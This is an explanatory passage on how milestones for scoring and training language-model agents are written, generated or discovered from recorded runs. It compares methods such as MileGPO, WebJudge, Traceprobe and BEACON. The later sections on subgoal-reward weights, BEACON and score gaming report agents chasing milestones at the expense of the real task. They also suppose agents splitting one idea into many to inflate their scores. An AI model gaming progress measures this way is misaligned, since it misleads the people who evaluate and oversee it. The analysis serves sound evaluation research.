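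On SWE-bench Pro, the two methods agreed on only four of the six pairs, a correlation of 0.33. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked last by the whole-run score but second by DynSTEER. Its whole-run score varied by about nine points between repetitions, so that score isn't a reliable standard here. The sample is also small, because only 39 of the 100 selected tasks remained after the researchers removed those whose software environment wouldn't load.

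SWE-bench Pro does have an independent standard, since every task comes with tests that show whether the agent fixed the program. Ranking the four agents by the share of tasks they solved would have given some idea of which method was more accurate, but Shi and colleagues don't report those shares.

### Milestones from a written workflow

A language model can write milestones more easily if someone has already written down how to do the task. *Pre-Act* (Rawat, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested customer-service agents that have to follow a company's workflow. In a workflow for tracking an order, for example, the agent first gets the order details. If the parcel has been delivered but the customer can't find it, the agent asks the customer to check the delivery location. If the parcel is still in the warehouse, the agent offers faster shipping or a discount.

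GPT-4 turned each workflow into a milestone graph. Each milestone is either a tool call, such as marking the problem as resolved, or a condition, such as the customer agreeing to pay. The graph can branch, so an agent handling an order that is still in the warehouse doesn't have to reach the milestones for a delivered order.

People then checked and corrected the graph before anyone used it to score an agent. This is the main difference from DynSTEER, which uses a program and a vote for the checking. Rawat and colleagues warn that the generated graphs "may not always be entirely accurate", but they don't report how many mistakes people found, so we know little about how good GPT-4's drafts were.

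For the tests, GPT-4 also played the customer and judged the conversations. The progress rate is the distance the agent has covered through the graph, divided by the distance from start to end. If a path has five steps and the agent completes three, its progress is 0.6.

In the gift card workflow, one of five in the study, the best agent completed the goal in 90% of conversations but had an average progress rate of 86%. Under the study's rule, completing the goal means reaching the end of the graph, so average progress should have been at least 90%. Either the judge sometimes accepted a goal without all of its milestones, or the progress calculation didn't suit every branch. Human correction of the graph evidently didn't prevent such inconsistencies, and the study doesn't compare GPT-4's verdicts with those of people.

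### Subgoals tested against success

Researchers can also test generated milestones without experts by checking whether agents that reach them tend to succeed. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) did this for web tasks in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. Gemini 2.5 Pro received the task, a screenshot of the first page and some worked examples, and had to divide the task into exactly four subgoals. The same model later judged whether an agent had completed them.

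No person approved the subgoals for each task. The researchers instead revised the prompt until the subgoals agreed well enough with the agent's actual success:

- When the agent completed all four subgoals, it had succeeded at the task in 79% of cases.
- When the agent succeeded, it had completed all four subgoals in 60% of cases.
- If one picks a successful run and a failed run at random, the successful one has the higher share of completed subgoals about 84% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%.

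The first two percentages fit a sample in which 38 of 63 successful runs and 10 failed runs completed every subgoal. A progress score based on these subgoals can therefore sort runs roughly, but a benchmark that required all four subgoals for success would reject 40% of the successful runs. Wang, Gooding and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and use the subgoals only as a sign of progress.

Their published examples show how such errors can arise. One task is to like all of a user's posts in a photography forum. The subgoals are to open the forum, search for the user's posts, like the first one and repeat this for "all other visible posts". An agent could miss the first two subgoals by working from the user's profile page, as one does in another example. An agent that likes the visible posts but not those further down could complete all four subgoals and still fail the task. For a task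 on a shopping site, the first subgoal is to search Wikipedia, so an agent that looks for the product in the shop would get no credit for that subgoal.

The percentages may also be too favourable. The researchers used the same kind of test to improve the prompt, and they don't mention a separate set of runs for the final check. The runs also came from an agent trained with rewards for completing generated subgoals, so it had learned to follow the routes that Gemini's subgoals describe. Agents with different training might skip more subgoals and still succeed.

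#### Rewards from generated subgoals

These subgoals were mainly intended for training, and the training results are further evidence about their quality. Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model, completed 43.0% of the tasks in WebArena-Lite when it was trained with rewards for subgoals. With otherwise similar training but no subgoal rewards, it levelled off at about 35%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also improved when it received the subgoals as a checklist while working, from 23.0% to 32.1%.

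The agent's success depended heavily on the weight of the subgoal reward. In a separate experiment, the agent succeeded in 30.9% of tasks without subgoal rewards, 36.4% with a weight of 0.3, and only 25.5% with a weight of 0.8. According to Wang, Gooding and colleagues, at the highest weight the agent had begun to pursue the subgoals at the expense of the task. Generated milestones can thus help guide an agent even when they aren't good enough to replace the real goal. The same would probably happen with hand-written milestones that an agent can satisfy without finishing the task.

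### Key points for a judge

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) presents Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Its automatic judge, WebJudge, first has a model list several key points that an agent must satisfy to complete the task, according to the project's *Online Mind2Web* page. For a request to find the cheapest red jacket in size M, these might be the colour, the size and sorting by price. WebJudge then decides whether the run as a whole succeeded, without using these generated milestones as a score.

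This suits live websites because no one has to repair a stored list of pages or buttons after a redesign. People still have to replace tasks that a website no longer supports.

People checked WebJudge's final verdicts but not its key points. The verdicts matched theirs on about 85% of runs, and WebJudge's estimates of an agent's success rate differed from theirs by 3.8 percentage points on average. The success rates are closer than the 85% agreement might suggest because opposite errors cancel out. If 45 of 300 verdicts are wrong, with 28 successes marked as failures and 17 failures marked as successes, the success rate is off by only 11 runs, or 3.7 points. Xue and colleagues also tested WebJudge on five other benchmarks.

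WebJudge is therefore better at estimating how often an agent succeeds than at deciding whether a particular run succeeded. Its results are also weak evidence of the key points' quality, because a judge can reach the right verdict despite an unnecessary key point, but a progress rate would count that key point every time.

### Asking people to rate the milestones

Experts can also read generated milestones and rate them. In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026), experts scored milestones from 1 to 5 on whether the things described exist, whether the order is workable and whether the level of detail is right. The average score was 4.42, and 87.7% of the milestones received a 4 or a 5. Fewer than 5% referred to things that didn't exist, mostly when the instructions were very ambiguous.

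A training process had already updated these milestones, so the ratings don't show how good a model's first attempt is. The three criteria also don't cover whether a milestone is necessary, so "Look up Anna's number in the contacts" would get full marks even though there are other ways to find the number.

Some systems give the model more information. In *DoVer* (2025), which looks for the causes of failures in teams of agents, a model extracts up to five milestones from a question, its correct answer and, if available, notes on how a person solved it. In the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of computer-use agents, a planning agent writes milestones from the request and the code that checks the final result. The extra information should make the milestones more accurate, but someone has to provide the answer or the checking code first.

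| Work | What the model works from | Who or what checks the milestones | Evidence of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | request, tools, starting state | a program and a majority vote | comparison with expert graphs |
| Rawat and colleagues | written workflow, tools | people | no figures for the drafts |
| Wang, Gooding and colleagues | request, screenshot, examples | no one for each task; researchers tune the prompt | relation to final success |
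| Xue and colleagues | request | no one; the judge uses them directly | agreement on final verdicts |
| *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* | request and training runs | experts, after training | ratings by experts |

A more direct test would score the same runs twice by the same rule, once with hand-written milestones and once with generated ones. Shi and colleagues had the recorded runs, expert graphs and generated graphs to do this for 509 ToolSandbox scenarios. Their published comparison changes the scoring method along with the milestones, so it can't separate the two effects. If both sets gave each run nearly the same score, it would hardly matter that the graphs differ in a fifth of their operations. If the scores differed, the runs with the largest differences would show which milestones a person still needs to check.

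## Can milestones be discovered from the runs themselves?

If most successful runs pass through a state that most failed runs never reach, that state probably matters. A program can look for such states in recorded runs, so neither a person nor a model has to write milestones in advance. Researchers have built several systems that find milestones or stages this way, mostly to train agents or to study how agents work. These systems find useful points in a run, but their lists aren't yet a fair basis for scoring different agents.

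### Doorways and demonstrations

The idea of discovering milestones from runs is older than language-model agents. If a simulated robot has to get from one room to another through a single doorway, its routes may vary, but every successful one goes through the doorway, which researchers call a bottleneck. *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density* (McGovern and Barto, 2001) describes a program that finds subgoals from what several solutions have in common. It treats the search as a multiple-instance problem, in which each run is a bag of states labelled as a success or failure, with no label for the state that made the difference. The program looks for a state with high "diverse density", meaning that many successful runs pass close to it and few failed ones do. In small grid worlds, an agent with such subgoals learned its task faster and could reuse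 what it had learned in related tasks.

Every successful run also passes through the start and the goal, so a program needs other knowledge to exclude the states near them. If there are two doorways, neither has to be on every successful route.

In *CompILE*, Kipf, Li and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to cut demonstrations into segments of varying length without giving it the boundaries. The network found the correct boundaries between subtasks in a two-dimensional world and in a continuous control task. An agent that could choose among the learned segments instead of single actions learned from rewards so rare that agents without such segments struggled. The network divides a run into stages, but it doesn't produce milestones, because it doesn't supply a condition that another run either meets or fails to meet.

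### States that successful runs share

Qian and colleagues apply the bottleneck idea to language-model agents in MileGPO. The agent attempts each training task eight times. The program merges the attempts into one graph, in which each distinct observation is a node and each action is an arrow to the next observation. Every state on a successful run, except the final one, is a possible milestone. The score of a state *v* is

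*S*(*v*) = max(*p*(*v*) − *p*, 0) + *m*(*v*) + 0.25 × *C*(*v*)

- *p*(*v*) is the success rate of the runs that visit *v*, and *p* is the success rate of all runs. Their difference shows how much more often runs through *v* succeed.
- *m*(*v*) is the coverage, the share of successful runs that visit *v*.
- *C*(*v*) is the connectivity, the number of arrows into and out of *v* divided by the highest such number for any state on a successful run.

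Suppose an agent attempts a task ten times and succeeds five times. State A appears in six of the runs, state B in all ten, and state C in only two.

| State | Runs through it | Successful runs through it | Success difference | Coverage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 5/6 − 5/10 = 0.33 | 5/5 = 1 | 1.33 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 5/10 − 5/10 = 0 | 5/5 = 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2/2 − 5/10 = 0.5 | 2/5 = 0.4 | 0.9 |

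C can't be necessary, because three of the five successful runs never went there. The success difference alone would still favour C because both runs through it succeeded, but that could easily be luck. If C had nothing to do with success, two runs picked at random would both be successful 22% of the time (5/10 × 4/9). Six runs picked at random would include all five successes only 2.4% of the time, so the evidence for A is much stronger.

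Adding coverage ranks A first, but it also gives B the maximum coverage score because B is on every successful run, even though B could just be the room where the agent starts. Connectivity adds at most 0.25, which can change the order of B and C but can't move either above A.

MileGPO therefore also measures whether reaching a candidate state brings the agent closer to the goal, and whether the action that led there did better than other actions from the same place. On ALFWorld's household tasks, a state that brings no measurable progress scores zero, which should usually remove a starting room. On WebShop, any state that appears in at least half of the successful runs is kept, so B would stay. Qian and colleagues chose these settings separately for each environment, so the method still involves some human judgement.

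The program also looks for traps, which are states that appear only in failed runs, either in several of them or repeatedly in one. The agent loses credit for moving towards a trap.

#### Results of training with discovered states

Qian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, with MileGPO and compared the method with GraphGPO, which uses no milestones and credits each action by how close it brings the agent to the goal. The table shows success rates as percentages. The ALFWorld tasks are of a type the agent had not seen in training.

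| Training method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GraphGPO, without milestones | 91.5 | 74.8 |
| Discovered milestones, all with equal weight | 89.7 | 73.8 |
| Discovered milestones, weighted by score | 90.9 | 77.2 |
| Full MileGPO, with the further checks | 94.6 | 78.6 |

With equal weights, the discovered milestones did slightly worse than no milestones. The gap on ALFWorld is only two or three of its 134 test tasks, so it may be chance, but nothing suggests that the unfiltered list helps. The full method's advantage is also less certain than it looks. Earlier published results give GraphGPO 78.7% on WebShop, which would cancel the gain there, and the study's margins come from testing one trained agent repeatedly rather than repeating the training.

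A training method can work with mediocre milestones because they are only one part of the reward, so these results don't show how accurate the milestones are. One could check their accuracy by comparing them with the subgoals that people wrote for the same household tasks in AgentBoard.

### Labels from a model that has read the run

A language model can also read a finished run and identify its milestones, as in *OS-Themis*. In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 the text of 300 runs and asked which steps made meaningful progress that could be confirmed from the text. GPT-5.2 read each run five times. A step counted as a milestone if the model picked it in at least three readings, and as an ordinary step if the model never picked it. The researchers discarded steps it picked only once or twice.

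Even a single model doesn't always identify the same milestones. When Wei, Ni and colleagues compared separate readings by GPT-5.2, about 23% of the milestones in one were missing from the other (F1 score of 77.1).

They used the labels to train a much smaller model to recognise milestones while an agent is working. It reads the task, the current step and up to five previous steps. Its F1 score was 62.0 and its accuracy was 94.1%. The accuracy means little, because the model's precision and recall imply that only about 7% of the steps were milestones, so a program that never reported one would have been right about 93% of the time.

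The purpose was to save money. A small, cheap agent handles most of each task, and a stronger model checks the screen when the detector reports a milestone. A second detector calls the stronger model when the agent is stuck. On the desktop tasks of OSWorld, the small agent EvoCUA-8B completed 43.3% of the tasks on its own, at 2 cents each. The stronger Kimi K2.5 completed 60.1% at 13 cents. Together they completed 58.2% at 5 cents.

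Checking at fixed intervals instead gave 55.1% on OSWorld at 7 cents per task. On WebArena, with a different pair of models, it gave 52.5%, compared with 58.8% for the two detectors. Checking at the right moments seems to help, but we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the milestones, because the fixed checks also replaced the detector for stuck agents.

The labels would make a poor score. The instructions allow GPT-5.2 to label only the last step of a run that takes five or six steps, but several steps of a longer run, so an agent could collect more milestones by taking more steps. Some labels also mark odd steps. In one published example, the task is to align text boxes on three slides, and the milestone is the step where the agent finds the "Right" command in a menu. Someone writing milestones by hand would more likely have chosen the aligned box.

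### Stages that the agent announces

In *Trajectories That Segment Themselves*, Jingxi Wei (2026) has coding agents mark the stages of a run as they work. The agent must state its current hypothesis about what causes a bug, and each new hypothesis begins a new stage. Everything the agent reads, edits or tests before it states the next hypothesis belongs to that stage. Stating the hypotheses adds about 10% to what the agent writes. The collection contains 904 runs, and a language model reviewed 2,721 of the stages.

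To test whether the stages reflect real changes in the agent's work, Wei deleted the announcements and had another model match the actions from each stage of a run to the hypotheses from that run. The model was right for 48% of 221 stages, 2.18 times the rate expected from guessing.

A larger comparison divided the same 374 runs in two ways, by the stages the agent announced and into blocks of equal length. The model matched 49.5% of the announced stages and 43.1% of the equal blocks, while guessing would have matched 20.8%. The agent's own boundaries were slightly better than arbitrary ones, and the difference is unlikely to be chance, but the equal blocks still achieved more than three quarters of the improvement over guessing.

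These boundaries are hard to recover without the announcements. Wei marked 13 runs by hand and found 24 of 40 boundaries to within one step, where random marks would have found about 11 or 12. But 38 of Wei's 62 marks were wrong. A simple rule that cuts a run whenever the agent runs a test did no better than chance.

The stages are meant as training data, but so far there is little evidence that they produce better agents. Wei trained a model on 2,551 pairs of hypotheses, one better and one worse, taken from the points where a new stage begins. The training changed none of the model's choices on 91 deliberately difficult test items. It changed four of 60 choices on items that resembled the training data. All four changes were improvements, but that could still be chance. In a pilot with 20 programming tasks, the agent solved 14 both before and after this training.

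A new stage doesn't necessarily mean progress, because agents often change their hypothesis after finding out it was wrong. The reviewing model rated 1,316 of the stages, almost half, as weak or wrong. If each stage counted as progress, an agent that tried five wrong ideas before identifying the cause of a bug would score six, while an agent that identified it immediately would score one.

### Milestones from a reference solution

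Traceprobe, a program for analysing coding agents, takes its milestones from the files that a known correct solution changes. It looks for the same five milestones in every task, so nobody has to write a list for each one. In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) used it on 2,500 runs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. The runs covered five combinations of a model and the software that runs it.

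| Milestone | Runs that reach it (range over the five combinations) |
|---|---|
| Reads a file that the reference solution changes | 97.8–99.8% |
| Edits such a file | 91.8–95.8% |
| Has edited all such files | 82.2–86.2% |
| Runs a check that passes | 1.4–4.4% |
| Takes a relevant action, such as reading one of the files or running a check | 99.8–100% |
| *For comparison: fixes the bug* | *64.2–78.4%* |

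Some of these milestones are reached by nearly every run, so they can't distinguish between agents. Almost no run reaches the passing check, even though most runs fix the bug. The detection is probably at fault, because by another of Traceprobe's measures about 38% of the runs include a recognised check near the end, and it's unlikely that nearly all of these checks failed.

Shu and colleagues use the milestones to measure how quickly an agent reaches the relevant code, which they stress is not the same as fixing it. If the milestones were weighted equally and used as a progress rate, the five combinations would score between 74.9% and 76.5%. They would rank in the same order as they do by bugs fixed, but a 14-point difference in bugs fixed would shrink to less than two points. An agent that correctly fixed a bug in a different file would also miss the milestones for editing the right files.

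Traceprobe is the only one of the four current approaches built for evaluation, though mainly to diagnose problems. In its comparisons of a failed run with a successful run on the same bug, the failed run typically first turned to a different function about 20 steps before it ended. Another warning sign is a search loop, in which the agent searches or reads at least ten times in a row without editing or testing anything. Search loops occurred in 56% of failed runs, but also in 41% of successful ones, so they are only a reason to take a closer look.

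### Does it matter how the agent got there?

MileGPO pools all the runs that visit a state and calculates one success rate for them. This makes sense only if an agent's chances from there don't depend much on how it arrived. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, state this condition as the milestone Markov property:

P(later stages | milestone state, earlier stages) ≈ P(later stages | milestone state)

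Once we know the state in which the agent reached the milestone, knowing its earlier actions barely helps us predict what will happen next. An agent that has to heat an egg needs to be holding the egg, but it shouldn't matter whether it found the egg in the fridge or on the counter.

Wang, Yan and colleagues use this assumption in their training method, BEACON, which judges each stage separately. An agent that finds the egg and later drops it still gets credit for finding it. The milestones come from rules that people designed for each environment, such as text patterns for picking up an object. A small model trained with these milestones completed 91.4% of its ALFWorld tasks, compared with 72.8% when it learned only from final results. Dropping half of the milestones reduced the success rate to 82.8%, and replacing them all with five random points in each run reduced it to 74.2%, hardly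 better than using no milestones.

The training therefore works even if some milestones are missing, but the remaining ones have to be in sensible places. Wang, Yan and colleagues describe discovering milestones automatically as an open problem.

#### When the assumption fails

The assumption can fail if there is a time limit. An ALFWorld agent in these experiments had 30 steps. Suppose 20 runs reach the egg, ten by step 5 and ten only at step 25. Eight of the early runs succeed, but only two of the late ones. The pooled success rate of 50% is far too low for the early runs and far too high for the late ones. Limited supplies cause the same problem when an agent has used up something it will need later.

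Including the remaining steps and supplies in the state could solve this, but fewer runs would then share each state. In the egg example, each success rate would be calculated from ten runs instead of 20, and MileGPO has only eight runs per task.

MileGPO also identifies a state by what the agent observes, so it can treat two different states as the same. For example, the text for an open microwave may be the same whether the agent is holding a clean egg or a dirty one. If the task is to put a clean egg in the microwave, MileGPO would then group runs that are nearly finished with runs that have missed a step.

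Earlier steps can also affect a language-model agent because it rereads its own text. An agent that wrote down the wrong room number at the start may still rely on it after reaching a milestone, even if the environment is in the correct state. In the MileGPO experiments, the agent saw only its last two steps, which limits this effect, but agents that see the whole run don't have this protection.

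Wang, Yan and colleagues acknowledge that time limits and carried resources weaken the assumption. They also compare final results across runs, which corrects some of the errors in training. A progress rate has no such correction and gives the early and the late agent the same credit for finding the egg.

### Could discovered milestones serve as a yardstick?

A score for comparing agents needs the same milestones for everyone. Only Traceprobe currently provides them.

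| Work | What it needs | Same milestones for every agent? | Built for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | several attempts at a task, some successful | no, each group of attempts has its own | training |
| Wei, Ni and colleagues | any recorded run | no | deciding when to call a stronger model |
| Jingxi Wei | an agent that announces its hypotheses | no | training data |
| Shu and colleagues | a reference solution | yes | diagnosis and evaluation |

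#### Tasks that nobody completes

MileGPO can't find any milestones without a successful run. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 66% chance of failing all eight attempts, and one that succeeds 1% of the time has a 92% chance. But partial credit is most useful on tasks that agents rarely or never complete, like the hacking challenges in which no agent obtained a flag.

Very easy tasks also cause trouble, because if all eight attempts succeed, the success difference is 0 for every state and the score depends only on coverage and connectivity.

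Evaluators could take the successful runs from a stronger agent or from people, or use a reference solution, as in Traceprobe. One demonstration shows only one route, so finding a bottleneck requires comparing several different solutions to see what they have in common.

#### Dependence on the agents in the sample

Adding another agent's runs can change the milestones. Suppose a second agent also makes ten attempts at the task with states A, B and C. It succeeds five times, always passes through B and never visits A or C. In the combined set of 20 runs, A still has a success difference of 0.33, but its coverage falls from 1 to 0.5, so its total falls from 1.33 to 0.83. A was the best milestone, but it now scores lower than B, the uninformative starting room, whose total is still 1. This happens only because the second agent solved the task without visiting A.

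Agents that learn from experience may also keep repeating a strategy when a better one exists. *APEX* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent in a 25-room maze and let it write notes on each attempt for the next. The agent settled on a route to a reward of 40 and never found the reward of 80, which an agent without memory occasionally reached. Milestones taken from its successful runs would have described the worse route.

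APEX is designed to prevent this by having a language model build a milestone graph from past runs and add options that the agent saw but never tried. It scored higher than five other methods on all nine text adventures in the study. The graph helps the agent explore, but it keeps changing as the agent learns, so scores based on it at different times would not be comparable.

Some features of successful runs depend less than others on which runs are sampled. When Shu and colleagues replaced the successful runs they used for comparison with the shortest successful run for each bug, their verdict on whether an agent had looked at the right files changed in 0.7% of cases, while their verdict on the stability of its edits changed in 22%. At least for fixing bugs, it is therefore safer to base milestones on which files matter than on how an agent edits them.

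A benchmark could make its scores comparable by freezing the milestones:

1. Collect runs from several different agents.
2. Find milestones in these runs and fix the list.
3. Use the list to score other agents, which had no part in choosing it.
4. Keep all the runs, so that every agent can be rescored if the list changes.

The list would still miss routes that none of the original agents took, though, as with hand-written lists, some of these would show up as successful runs with low scores. It might also favour new agents that resemble the original ones. The four projects haven't tested frozen milestones in this way, so we don't know how well a list from one group of agents would predict another group's success.

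#### Signs of success that aren't causes

A state can be common in successful runs without contributing to success. If strong agents in a sample tend to open a help page first and weak agents don't, the help page will look like a milestone even if opening it doesn't help. MileGPO avoids this mistake because all the runs in a group come from the same agent, but it can make others.

An example that Qian and colleagues present as a successful correction seems to be such a mistake. The agent had to buy a green, x-small, youth-fit shirt for less than $40. In a successful run it searched with the right price limit, and in a failed run it searched for shirts between $40 and $50. The method gave more credit to the search with the right limit, but both searches found the same $16.99 shirt, and the agent opened it in both runs.

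The runs differ in a more important way on the product page, where only the successful agent chose "youth". WebShop's formula gives one point for each of the request's six attributes, three options and price limit, for a total of ten. The failed run scored 0.9, the score it would get if only the fit was missing. The search with the wrong price was careless, but it doesn't appear to have caused the failure.

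Evaluators could settle such cases by starting the agent several times from the results of each search and comparing how often it buys the right shirt. If the success rates were about equal, the better search shouldn't count as a milestone. This test requires an environment that can be reset to a chosen state, as does the milestone method for dangerous capabilities. It would be easier to have a person review the list of discovered milestones. Anyone who knows the task would cross out the starting room, but a plausible milestone, such as the better search, is harder to reject.

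#### Agents that could game the score

Jingxi Wei's agents had nothing to gain from announcing more hypotheses. If each stage earned points, an agent could split one idea into five small ones and score higher for the same work. Training that rewards extra stages would make this habit more common even if the agent didn't intend it.

BEACON shows that training can go badly wrong even when the agent can't change the milestones. Wang, Yan and colleagues removed the reward for the final result, so the agent learned only from its progress within each stage. Its success rate on ALFWorld fell from 91.4% to 23.4% because it learned to reach milestones in ways that led to failure later. On WebShop, its success rate fell only from 75.6% to 67.9%, probably because the milestones there are closer to the goal.

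An agent that also chose its own milestones would have even more ways to go wrong. Its announcements can help a developer understand a run, but the boundaries used for scoring should come from a fixed list or a separate program.
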